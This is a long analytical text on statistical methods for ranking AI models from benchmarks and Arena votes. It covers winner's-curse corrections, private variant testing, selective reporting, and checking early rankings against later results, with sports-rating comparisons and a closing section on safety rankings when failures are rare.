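The size of the correction depends less on the number of models than on the number of tasks and how close the top scores are. Tau2 Airline has only seven models but needs a correction of 3 points. LiveBench, with 81 models, needs a correction of almost 4 points on 50 instruction-following tasks, but only 0.12 points on the pooled tasks, where one model is clearly ahead.

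To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random 200 times. They ranked the models on one half and scored the leader again on the other. The leader's first score was too high by an average of 2.38 points, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73. These errors are larger than they would be on the full benchmarks, because halving the tasks makes the winner's curse about 1.4 times as large.

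In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the correction cut the leader's average excess over its true score from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error of a single score (the root mean squared error) fell less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because the correction leaves most of the noise in place.

The method assumes the tasks are independent draws from one population, although models may do well or badly on the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, resampling whole software projects to allow for related tasks raised the correction by only 0.04 points. The proof also assumes that models fall into groups of exactly equal ability, with clear gaps between the groups. When real differences are about as large as the noise, the method can correct too little or too much. It doesn't account for variation between repeated runs, training on the test questions or selective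 reporting.

An analyst who has only total scores can't use this method, but can shrink the scores toward a prior. The analyst can also choose the leader on the existing results and then report its score on new tasks, since good luck on the old tasks doesn't carry over. Running new tasks is worth the effort when an announcement depends on a single winning score.

### Private tests on Arena

A developer can produce a winner's curse before its model appears on any leaderboard by entering several versions on Arena anonymously and releasing the one with the highest rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few large companies did this often. They collected random Arena contests from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google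 had ten, and no academic laboratory had any.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. To measure the benefit of private testing, they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site, then named LMArena, argues that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise because their intervals overlap. That is correct, since two identical copies with margins of about 21 points would differ by 12 points on average. But a developer that publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

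The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and, elsewhere, about 50 points from testing 20. Testing more variants should bring a larger gain, so the two figures can't both assume the same spread in the variants' ratings. LMArena objects that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily, and the simulated gain is proportional to it. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

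The bell-curve calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest rating among 50 identical variants is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. With 27 variants and 1,000 votes each, the excess would be about 22 points. Even 11 points can matter, since only 6 points separated fifth place from tenth on Arena's overall table in late November.

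Variants also differ in quality, and a developer that finds and releases its best one has improved its product. LMArena considers this a benefit of private testing. The score is misleading only to the extent that luck influenced the choice, provided that the public gets the same version. Meta may not have met that condition with Llama 4. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks. In a score matrix, the row for Llama 4 would then combine the best results of several systems.

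Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) received 29.7% between them. When the researchers trained a model mostly on Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. If such training does raise Arena ratings, new votes won't remove the advantage, because the model has become better at answering the kind of prompts Arena's users write. An analyst would need results from a different source to see whether the model has improved at anything else.

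### Arena's rules for new models

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on private variants, such as three per developer at a time. LMArena kept private testing open to all developers, as far as its capacity allowed. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes.

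Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, contains the current rules. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it appears on the leaderboard. If some of its votes date from before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has "enough fresh votes". Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* dates this label to September 2025. The label applies regardless of how many variants the developer tested, so it covers more cases than the original plan, but Arena no longer specifies how many new votes are enough.

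Developers may still test many variants on Arena and withdraw an unreleased one during testing. Arena gives the results for unreleased models only to their developers. Once testing of a public model starts, however, nobody can stop it, and Arena will publish the score. A developer that wants an early score for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical.

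If Arena pools new votes with the old ones, the excess shrinks at a predictable rate. Suppose a model's rating is 22 points too high after 1,000 private votes. After 2,000 new votes, the pooled rating is still about 7 points too high. Discarding the private votes would remove the excess immediately but widen the interval. Arena sometimes restricts the votes it counts. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four tables using only votes from 1 July onward, though it gave no reason in its changelog.

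An analyst should assume a model's preliminary score is probably a little too high, and avoid ranking the model above another that it leads by only a few points.

### Near-copies on the public leaderboard

Counting only new votes would stop developers from benefiting from luck in private tests, but a developer could still release several nearly identical models and let them all compete in public. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse this strategy in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. Each copy gets its own random votes, which gives the developer another chance at a lucky rating. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

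A copy also changes the set of opponents, which can help or hurt the original. Hays and colleagues prove that with enough models and votes, this effect is too small to cancel the benefit of the extra chance. The benefit exists even if voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. It requires only that the developer's model could win, but isn't certain to win, a table the developer cares about, such as the one for open-weight models.

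They then simulated votes using Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026 as the true strengths. One extra copy raised some models by seven or more places. The gains were largest on the coding, expert and multi-turn tables, which have fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. Models in crowded parts of a table gained the most, and the very best and worst gained little.

Their remedy, *You-Rank-We-Rank*, requires each developer to rank its own models in advance. Arena would compute the ratings as usual. If a model's rating was higher than that of a model its developer had ranked above it, Arena would then lower it to match. Suppose a developer submits two identical copies, which get ratings of 1052 and 1069. If it ranked the first copy higher, both end up with 1052. If it ranked the second higher, the ratings stay as they are. Either way, the developer's best rating is that of the copy it ranked first,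 so submitting a second copy doesn't give it another chance at a high rating. In the simulations, the average gain from copies was about zero, though a few models still rose by up to two places because the copies changed the set of opponents.

The remedy doesn't require Arena to identify which models are copies. It also makes the overall ranking more accurate when developers know the true order of their own models, and in the simulations it usually helped even when they got some of that order wrong.

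But developers may have a reason to give a false order. Suppose a company's closed model is slightly better than its open-weight model, but only the open-weight model could rank first in a table. If the company honestly lists the closed model first, an unluckily low rating for that model would pull the open-weight model down too. Applying the rule separately within each table solves this, but the same two models could then appear in opposite orders in different tables. Another version of the rule ignores the developer's order once the votes clearly separate two models.

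A bigger problem is that developers add models to a live leaderboard over time, so a developer could submit copies of a model one by one, ranking each new copy above the earlier ones, until one gets a high rating. Hays and colleagues leave this for later work.

Legitimate entries can have the same effect as copies. In July 2026 Arena added Claude Opus 5 to several tables at both high and maximum reasoning effort. Comparing developers by their best entry favors those with more entries. An analyst can avoid this by choosing one setting for each model before looking at the ratings.

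### Benchmarks missing from developers' reports

Developers also select results when they decide which benchmarks to include in an announcement. Suppose a model is tested on ten equally difficult benchmarks, and its scores vary around its general level with a standard deviation of 5 points. If its developer publishes only the best five scores, their average will be about 3.7 points too high. Publishing more results doesn't remove the bias, since the best 50 of 100 would average about 4 points too high. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found that choosing particular datasets similarly distorted the apparent performance of forecasting models, even as the number of datasets grew.

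The scores developers do publish may be accurate. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, developers' own results on GPQA Diamond match independent runs. Epoch AI compared the best model from each developer it tracks. The scores had a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so small exaggerations could have gone unnoticed. The comparison also can't detect results that developers left out.

Few published results have a second source. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark and found that 98.2% of them had results from only one party. Risk evaluations are often missing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only four of 13 companies evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release.

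It is hard to show that developers selectively leave out bad scores. Ho and colleagues found no clear difference, but they compared only 9 reported benchmarks with 10 unreported ones. They also counted a benchmark as reported if any major developer had ever published a score on it, so their test could miss a developer that publishes scores on a benchmark for its strong models but not for a weak one.

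*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tried to measure the bias from selective reporting directly, using published results on standard datasets. The Heckman correction, a method from economics, fits one equation for the scores and another for whether a score is reported. If the unexplained parts of the two equations are positively correlated, researchers tend to report scores that are better than expected. The estimated correlation was 0.87 for a pair of image datasets and −0.90 for machine translation, which would mean that translation researchers preferred to report their worse results. In 8 of the 13 fits, the estimate reached its limit of 1 or −1, a sign that the method had failed.

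The correction needs a factor that affects whether a score appears but not the score itself, such as a journal's page limit or a dataset's release date. The data contained no such factor. The paper concludes that leaderboards built from such results have a selection bias of unknown size. The direction of the bias is also unclear because the estimates conflict.

### What to assume about a missing score

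Suppose model A has published scores of 70, 66, 60 and 64 on four benchmarks, for an average of 65. Model B has published scores on only the first two, 74 and 68. The lowest scores by any model on the other two are 50 and 52.

| Treatment of B's missing scores | B's average | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 71 | B |
| Predicted from B's average lead of 3 points | 68 | B |
| Unknown, between the lowest and predicted scores | 61 to 68 | Unclear |
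| Set to the lowest score of any model | 61 | A |

Prediction assumes that B would do as well on the missing benchmarks as on the published ones. That is reasonable if the gaps are unrelated to B's results, but if the developer hid two bad scores, the predictions are too high. The score matrices behind these methods have the same weakness. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that popular models and benchmarks are overrepresented among the filled cells in their data, but the usual mathematical guarantees assume random gaps. Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues (2025), in *N²-Bench*, found that methods that work well with random gaps often struggle on real data. Methods that fill a gap from the most similar rows or columns were often competitive and more stable.

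Setting missing scores to the lowest value gives developers a reason to publish all their results, so it can suit a buyer who has announced the required benchmarks in advance. It is unfair to apply this rule generally, because a developer may skip a test that is too expensive, too easy to be informative or newer than the model. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), which relied on public scores, says that it underrepresents or omits organisations that publish no technical reports, however capable their models are.

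Treating the missing scores as unknown is usually the most honest choice, and the analyst can still work out which scores would change the order. B stays ahead of A unless its two missing scores average less than 59, 3 points below A's average on the same tests. A gap that small is plausible, so the two models should share first place for now. The analyst should be more suspicious of the omission if B's developer published scores on both benchmarks for its previous model, or if most rivals report them.

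Running B on one of the missing benchmarks may be enough to decide which ranks higher. If B scores 52 on the third, it needs 66 on the fourth to match A's average, and A scored only 64 there.

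## Testing whether an early ranking predicts later results

An analyst can follow every rule for priors, intervals and corrections and still produce a ranking that predicts badly, because each of those methods rests on assumptions that may be wrong. To test a ranking, the analyst can save it on a fixed date, wait for new results, and count how often the order was right. Sports analysts have run many tests of this kind, but the AI studies mostly split existing data instead.

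### Freezing the ranking

*2015 Early Season Power Rankings* (2015), from the sports statistics site Inpredictable, is a good model for this kind of test. For three years, the site's author saved a set of published rankings of professional American football teams after the fourth week of the season. After each season, the author sorted the teams by their winning percentage from week 5 to week 16 and measured how well each saved ranking agreed with that order. The author left out the first four weeks because the people who made the rankings had already seen those games.

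Someone ranking AI systems should save the ratings as well as the order, because the ratings give the probability that one system in a pair will outperform the other. They should also decide in advance which later results will count, such as all scores that two named testers publish in the next three months. Otherwise they may be tempted to pick the results that agree with the ranking.

An analyst also needs to compare the ranking with simple prediction methods, called *baselines*. In sport, the usual baseline is to always pick the home team. For AI systems, an analyst could always pick the newer model, or use the prior without any early results. If the full ranking predicts later results no better than the prior alone, the early results didn't help.

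### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

Suppose an analyst ranks four systems A, B, C, D, with Bradley-Terry ratings that give the probabilities in the table. Later, a tester compares each pair once on new tasks. The higher-ranked system wins every time, except that C beats B.

| Pair | Chance given to the favorite | Later winner | Penalty | Penalty if the chance had been 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
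| A–B | 60% | A | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| A–C | 69% | A | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| A–D | 84% | A | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| B–C | 60% | C | 0.92 | 4.61 |
| B–D | 78% | B | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| C–D | 70% | C | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.43 | 0.78 |

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs that the ranking got right, here five out of six, or 83%. Many papers instead report *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, or 0.67 here. A tau of 0 means the ranking did no better than a coin toss. Inpredictable uses *Spearman's rank correlation*, which depends on the number of places $d$ that each of the $n$ systems moved. The later order is A, C, B, D, so B and C each moved one place:

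$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$$

All these measures ignore how confident the predictions were. *Log loss* takes that into account. If $p_k$ is the probability that the analyst gave to the result that actually happened in comparison $k$, then over $K$ comparisons

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln p_k$$

A lower log loss is better, and giving every system a 50% chance scores 0.69. The analyst's log loss is 0.43. A second analyst who published the same order but gave every favorite a 99% chance would have the same accuracy but a log loss of 0.78, which is worse than the 50% baseline. Nearly all of that loss comes from the one wrong prediction.

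*Calibration* means that results given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Six pairs are far too few to check this. If the favorite has a 70% chance in each of 40 pairs, about 28 favorites should win. If only 22 do, the shortfall is about two standard errors, so the ratings are probably too far apart and need more shrinkage. Calibration alone doesn't make a ranking useful, since someone who gives both systems in every pair a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated.

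Pairwise accuracy is easy to misread for two reasons. First, pairs share systems, so they aren't independent. One overrated newcomer among ten models can make nine of the 45 pairs wrong. Leaving out each model in turn shows how much the accuracy depends on any one of them. Second, the highest accuracy a ranking can be expected to reach depends on how close the systems are. If the better system in each pair wins 55% of the time, even someone who knew the true ratings would pick the winner only 55% of the time. Low accuracy may therefore mean that the ranking is poor or that the systems are nearly equal, and comparing it with a baseline on the same pairs helps distinguish the two.

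### Testing on the data behind the ranking

Sietsema tested his least-squares ratings for ultimate frisbee on the same regular-season games he had used to compute them. They came about a quarter of a point closer to the actual score margins than the sport's official ratings did, but least squares had an advantage because it is designed to fit those margins. When he counted the games in which a lower-ranked team won, the two systems did about equally well. His data also included postseason games, 1,015 of them in the men's division in 2019, which would have made a fairer test.

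The same mistake is easy to make with AI benchmarks. Suppose an analyst ranks models by their average on five benchmarks, then compares that ranking with a later index that averages ten, including the original five. Even if all the models were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the early average would correlate at 0.71 with the later one, and about 75% of pairs would be in the same order. To avoid this built-in agreement, the later index has to leave out the original five benchmarks.

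Testing a ranking on a random held-out part of the data keeps the test results out of the ranking, but it still lets later results help predict earlier ones, such as a March result helping to predict a game from the previous November. BenchPress's test on new releases was better in this respect because it used only earlier models. The Epoch index's fit to time horizons compares two measures of ability, so it doesn't test a forecast.

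### What an eighth of a season shows

Wolfson and Koopmeiners (2015), in *Who's good this year?*, examined how many results a ranking needs before it predicts well. They used seven to ten seasons from each of the four major American sports leagues. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model and a model of winning margins to part of a season, both adjusted for home advantage, and predicted the winners of the remaining games. They did this for seven shares of the season, from 12.5% to 87.5%, and averaged the accuracy over 100 random splits for each.

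After an eighth of the season, the ratings were already informative about basketball teams, but much less so about teams in the other three sports. Basketball accuracy levelled off after 25 to 30 games, at up to 70%. Football ratings started poorly, with only two games per team, but kept improving in most seasons. Baseball predictions never got above 58%, even with about 140 games per team. Hockey predictions never got above 60%, and in two seasons, always picking the home team beat ratings built from half the season's games.

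| League | Games per team | Games in an eighth of the season | Odds of a correct pick, relative to always picking the home team | Accuracy gained per game, first quarter of season | Accuracy gained per game, 87.5% of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football (NFL) | 16 | 2 | 1.46 | 2.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Basketball (NBA) | 82 | about 10 | 1.41 | 0.91 points | 0.34 points |
| Hockey (NHL) | 82 | about 10 | 1.09 | 0.29 points | 0.13 points |
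| Baseball (MLB) | 162 | about 20 | 1.06 | 0.12 points | 0.053 points |

The fourth column uses the margin model fitted to 87.5% of the season. Home teams win about 60% of basketball games, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying by 1.41 gives odds of about 2.1 to 1, or 68% correct. Based on the last column, one football game adds about 26 times as much accuracy as one baseball game. The paper's text gives a ratio of about 65, which doesn't match its table.

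Wolfson and Koopmeiners suggest two reasons for the differences. Basketball teams score many times in a game, so luck tends to even out, while one deflected shot can decide a hockey game. Teams in hockey and baseball may also be more evenly matched, which lowers the accuracy any ranking could reach.

Both reasons also apply to AI. A benchmark with 500 graded tasks, like a basketball game, provides more information than a single Arena vote, which is more like a hockey game, so the number of results means little unless we know how much information each one provides. Rival flagship models are also closely matched. As with BenchPress, a ranking can order close pairs poorly and still have high overall accuracy because many other pairs are easy, so the analyst should report accuracy for close pairs separately.

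The study is only indirect evidence about early rankings, because its "eighth of a season" is a random eighth and includes games from every month. Wolfson and Koopmeiners chose random splits to remove the effect of teams changing over the season. They expect a split by date to give similar patterns but didn't test this.

### Which rating methods predict best

In *Ranking rankings*, Barrow, Drayer and colleagues (2013) compared eight ranking methods, each tested once with only wins and losses and once with score margins. Their data covered 32 seasons of professional basketball, 112 of professional baseball, 22 of college basketball and 56 of college football. For each season they used *20-fold cross-validation*, which divides the games into 20 parts, predicts each part from the other 19, and averages the errors.

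They then ranked the methods within each season and compared the average ranks using the Friedman test. In all four sports, the average ranks differed by more than chance would produce. In both college sports, the versions with margins usually predicted better than those without. In college football, least squares and a random-walker method, related to the Markov chain method in the Michigan comparison, did significantly better than the rest.

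College football is the closest of the four to AI evaluation because its schedule is sparse. The result is therefore a reason to use score gaps where they exist instead of reducing a benchmark to a win or a loss. But 20-fold cross-validation trains each method on 95% of the season's games, so it can't show which method would do best after the third week. Methods with stronger priors probably have a larger advantage that early in the season.

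An official ranking can also predict results less accurately than a simple alternative. Lasek (2013) turned the points in FIFA's ranking of national football teams into match predictions and compared them with predictions from several other methods. A version of Elo predicted best, and several others also did better than the official ranking.

When a test uses only a few results, it is easy to choose ones that favor a particular ranking. As evidence that Powerwise predicts better than the NPI, Feldman and Bomparola describe two games in the 2025 men's lacrosse tournament. Powerwise had ranked Gettysburg above Washington & Lee and Cortland above York, the NPI had ranked both pairs the other way round, and Gettysburg and Cortland won. Feldman and Bomparola concede that this is "somewhat circumstantial". A full test would count every tournament game on which the two rankings disagreed, since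 only those games can show a difference in accuracy. It would need a fair number of them, because if two equally good rankings disagreed on 30 games, one of them would still be right on 20 or more about 10% of the time.

### Preseason ratings against late-season ones

A preseason rating uses no results from the season, so it is a useful baseline for later ratings, and sometimes a hard one to beat. KenPom's *Score another one for pre-season ratings* (2012) filled out that year's college basketball tournament bracket twice, once from Ken Pomeroy's preseason ratings and once from his ratings just before the tournament, which no longer included the preseason prior. Up to the semi-finals, the preseason bracket had 40 of 60 teams right and the later bracket had 39. The preseason bracket had fewer correct teams in the first round (21 to 22) but more correct quarter-finalists (7 to 5).

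One tournament is weak evidence, and the picks in a bracket aren't independent, because when a team loses early, every later pick of that team is also wrong. Pomeroy says the draw happened to suit the preseason ratings, and he suspects the later ratings would have a lower average prediction error. He tells readers not to fill out brackets this way, and concludes that 30 to 35 games aren't enough to measure a team's true strength.

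Several tournaments provide better evidence. Ezekowitz (2016), in *Preseason Unranked to Ranked*, looked at 90 teams since 2007 that were outside the top 25 in the preseason poll but inside it just before the tournament. Judging by their seeds, they should have won a total of 125.7 games. They won 98, or 22% fewer. The other 344 teams in the comparison won 461 games against an expected 425. This fits regression to the mean, because the seeding did not discount good luck during the season.

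The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.003 suggests. In *Don't Trust Teams That Have Outperformed Expectations*, Ezekowitz (2016) notes that three teams had just missed the preseason top 25 and that his cutoff gave significant results, but he doesn't report the results for other cutoffs. He also found no difference for teams that had fallen out of the rankings, although regression to the mean should have made them do better than their seeds. Still, *Finishing How They Started* (Smith, Wilck and Buck, 2026) also identifies the preseason ranking as a very significant predictor of tournament performance.

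An opinion article in The Hill argues instead that preseason polls are mainly entertainment. It notes that in one season, no weekly poll from week 1 onward included more than three teams that missed the tournament, and the last four polls included none. But voters in those late polls had already seen most of the results that decided who qualified, so the figures partly test the polls on the data voters used. The preseason poll can also do well on this measure. In another season, according to KenPom, only two of its 25 teams missed the tournament, which was better than normal.

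The equivalent test for a new AI model is to save two rankings on the same day. One uses only the predecessor's results and the typical improvement between versions, and the other also uses the new model's early scores. If, after several releases, the first kind of ranking has predicted later results nearly as well as the second, the analyst has been giving the early scores too much weight.

### One trial against eighty

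Language models usually generate answers with some randomness, so a second run of the same benchmark can rank them differently. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) measured how well a ranking from one run agrees with a ranking from many. They ran 20 models 80 times on each question of four mathematics competitions with 30 questions each. They ranked the models from a single attempt per question, using 69 methods, and compared these rankings with the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 attempts.

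On the individual competitions, the best method reached a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.86. Ignoring ties, that puts 89% to 93% of the 190 pairs of models in the right order. With all 120 questions pooled, the best tau was 0.865, so about 13 pairs were still in the wrong order. Twenty-one methods shared that result, including one that gives the same order as simple accuracy, so using a more elaborate method brought no improvement when the data were complete.

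Hariri and colleagues also tried using answers from one run of each model in *greedy* mode as a prior, counting them as earlier evidence. In this mode, a model always picks its most probable next word or word piece. The prior reduced the variation between single-run rankings by 16% to 52% and gave the best results on three of the four competitions, but it didn't help on the hardest one. On the pooled questions it made the rankings less accurate, lowering tau from 0.865 to 0.786, because some models do relatively better in greedy mode than in normal use.

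Stability can also mislead because a method may make the same mistakes every time. Single-run rankings from Nanson's rule, an election method, agreed best with the rule's own ranking from all 80 runs (a tau of 0.892) but much less well with the order by accuracy (0.807). An analyst who checks only whether a leaderboard keeps the same order over time could choose such a method.

The single run and the 80 runs used the same questions, so these figures are about accuracy on that benchmark and are probably close to the best case for predicting later results. A harder and more useful test would be to rank the models on one year's competition and use that ranking to predict their order on the next year's.

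### When new models are stronger than the old ones

A tester can save money by running a new model on a small part of a benchmark and using older models' results to predict its full score. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models on each. In the main experiments, the methods had complete results for some models and at most 50 answers from each of the others.

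In one experiment, the researchers chose the fully tested models at random. In the other, they used the weakest half as the fully tested models and predicted the scores of the top 30%, to imitate the release of new flagship models. The table gives the average error in the predicted score, in percentage points, for five of the methods.

| Method | Similar models, 50 answers | Similar models, 200 answers | Stronger models, 50 answers | Stronger models, 200 answers |
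|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Matrix completion (PCA) | 3.7 | 2.1 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Item response theory (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For models similar to the older ones, nearly every method beat the plain average. The regression, which learns from older models how answers to the sampled questions relate to the full score, did better than methods that select the most informative questions. But the relationship it had learned from weak models didn't hold for stronger ones. Its error on them was nearly three times that of the plain average, and quadrupling the number of answers barely helped.

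Only AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, beat the plain average in both experiments. It starts with the average on the tested questions and adjusts for whether those questions were unusually easy or hard:

$$\hat{s} = \bar{s}_{\text{tested}} + \frac{N - n}{N}\left(\bar{g}_{\text{untested}} - \bar{g}_{\text{tested}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tested questions out of $N$, $\bar{s}_{\text{tested}}$ is the new model's actual average score on them, and the two $\bar{g}$ terms are its predicted averages on the untested and tested questions. Suppose a model gets 60% on 50 questions from a benchmark of 1,000, while a program trained on older models' answers predicts 55% on those 50 and 50% on the other 950. The tested questions are probably about 5 points easier than the rest, so the estimate for the whole benchmark is $60 - 0.95 \times 5$, or about 55%. If the program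 underestimates the new model by the same amount on every question, the error cancels out, which is why the method still works when the new model is stronger than the older ones.

AIPW's advantage is small, though. With stronger models, the plain average of 100 answers had an error of 3.1 points, lower than AIPW's 4.0 with 50. Zhang and colleagues say that doubling the sample lets the plain average beat every other method, even for similar models. Their averaged results don't support this, since the regression with 50 answers had a lower error than the plain average with 100 (2.9 points against 3.3). Still, testing on more questions is the safer choice for a possible new leader.

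The experiment is harder than ranking most real releases, because an analyst ranking a new flagship normally has full results for the previous one. It also measures errors in the scores, not in the ranking. If a method rated all the strong models 13 points too low, their relative order could still be right, but each might rank below an older model that it beats. An analyst can check for this by predicting the latest flagships' scores from older models only and seeing whether the predictions are mostly too high or mostly too low.

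### First and later ratings on Arena

Arena's ratings allow a direct test of whether early rankings predict later ones, because Arena publishes a first rating for each model and then keeps collecting votes. Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 on the front-end table fell from 23 points to 2 in two weeks. But this is only one pair of models, and it was noticed because the change was large, so it can't show how reliable first ratings are in general.

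A proper test would include every model released over some period and compute each model's later rating only from votes cast after its first rating. Arena's published ratings pool old and new votes, which makes them look more stable than they are. If equally good models were first rated on 1,000 votes each and later on the same 1,000 plus 3,000 more, about two-thirds of pairs would still keep their order. The test should also compare each model with rivals listed at both dates, since the whole scale can shift when new models are added.

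If the published margins are right, ratings should change by about as much as the two standard errors together imply. For example, a first rating with a standard error of 6 points and a later one with a standard error of 3 should typically differ by about $\sqrt{6^2 + 3^2}$, or 7 points. If the typical change is 14, the margins are too narrow. An average fall among models that started in first place is the winner's curse, while an average fall among all new models would suggest that private testing or early voters had inflated their first ratings.

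### How fast old results should lose weight

Sports ranking systems often give recent games more weight because teams change as players get injured and young teams improve. Sietsema describes how USA Ultimate, which governs ultimate frisbee in the United States, multiplies the weight of a game in week $t$ of an $n$-week season by $2^{t/n - 1}$. A game in the first week therefore counts about half as much as one in the last.

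The evidence for giving recent results more weight is mixed. The economists Daniel Stone and Jeremy Arkes studied the college basketball tournaments from 2001 to 2016, and their results suggest that giving recent games more weight might improve the seeding, according to Inside Science. The effect they found grew stronger in 2010, when the organizers began treating games from the whole season equally. But Smith and colleagues found that teams that win their conference tournament, just before the national one, often do worse than expected, perhaps because the selectors overvalue recent wins. Old results can also stay useful for years. In *Let's talk about FAU*, kenpom counts 36 college basketball teams that entered the preseason top ten after five seasons outside it. Only 10 of them finished the season in the top ten.

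A released AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, usually stay fixed, while the tasks, harnesses and rivals change. A year-old result is therefore still good evidence for ranking the same model on the same tasks with the same harness. It loses value when any of these changes, which can happen suddenly. If a company updates the model without renaming it, or changes its safeguards, the analyst should treat it as a new system and use the old results only as a prior.

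One way to set the weight of an old result is

$$w = \frac{1}{s^2 + h^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard error of the measured gap between two systems, and $h$ is how much such gaps typically differ between the old conditions and the ones the ranking is for. For a sports team, $h$ grows with time. For a fixed model under unchanged conditions it stays at zero. Take a year-old gap with a standard error of 3 points, measured in the right harness, and a gap from last week with the same standard error but from a harness where $h$ is 4. Their weights are 1/9 and 1/25, so the older result counts nearly three times as much.

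The analyst can estimate $h$ by running some pairs of models under both conditions. If the changes in the gaps have a standard deviation of 5 points, and random error alone would produce a standard deviation of 3, then $h$ is $\sqrt{5^2 - 3^2} = 4$. Results from the same outdated harness may also share an error. In the worst case, they share the whole 4 points. Averaging ten of them then reduces the random part from 3 points to about 1 but leaves the total uncertainty above 4, so ten old results may be little more informative than two.

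New, stronger models push older ones down the ranking without changing how the older ones compare with each other. A forecast that a model would be third hasn't failed if two stronger models came out the following week, so the analyst should score only pairs in which both models were in the frozen ranking. AI testers tend to stop running models that have fallen behind, so the pairs with later results are mostly pairs of successful models. The analyst should therefore publish how many of the frozen pairs could not be scored for lack of later results.

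## Ranking systems by safety when failures are rare

A safety ranking is hard to check against later results, because a fairly safe system may finish a round of testing without a *failure*, meaning a run in which it does something the tester counts as unsafe. Suppose one system fails in 1% of runs and another in 2%. Over 100 runs, the first has a 37% chance of no failures and the second has a 13% chance. Telling them apart with 80% power takes about 2,300 runs of each.

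### Severity, effort and safeguards

Failures differ in severity, so counting them isn't enough. Suppose system A has 12 minor failures and no serious ones in 300 runs, while system B has two minor failures and one serious one. If a serious failure counts as much as five minor ones, B is safer, with 7 points to A's 12. If it counts as much as 20, A is safer, with 12 points to B's 22. The order changes at a weight of ten, and the data don't determine whether the right weight is above or below that. The analyst should list failures by severity and state the weight at which the order changes.

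The number of failures also depends on how hard the tester looked for them. Suppose each attempt to get past a system's safeguards has a 0.5% chance of working. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, while one who makes 1,000 is almost certain to. Ranking systems by their known failures therefore penalizes the most heavily tested ones, unless every system faces the same number of attempts from equally skilled testers.

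Safeguards cause a similar problem, because testers sometimes switch off a product's safety classifiers. The results then apply to the model alone rather than the whole product, so an analyst shouldn't compare them with results from another system tested with its classifiers on.

### Why a spotless record can be weaker evidence

Suppose system A has no failures in 20 runs and system B has one failure in 200. Ranking by observed failure rate puts A first, at 0% compared with 0.5% for B. But 20 runs are too few to rule out a much higher true failure rate for A.

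The *one-sided 95% upper limit* is the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the results. At any higher rate, a record this good would occur less than 5% of the time. With no failures in $n$ runs, the limit $p$ satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For A, this gives about 14%. For B, the equation also has to include the chance of exactly one failure:

$$(1-p)^{200} + 200\,p\,(1-p)^{199} = 0.05$$

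The upper limit on B's failure rate is about 2.4%, so B probably fails in no more than one run out of 42, while A could be failing in one out of seven. A would need 126 runs without a failure to lower its upper limit to B's.

When a system has no failures in $n$ runs, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This gives 15% for 20 runs, which is slightly too high, and 1% for 300. The numerator rises to 4.7 with one failure and 6.3 with two.

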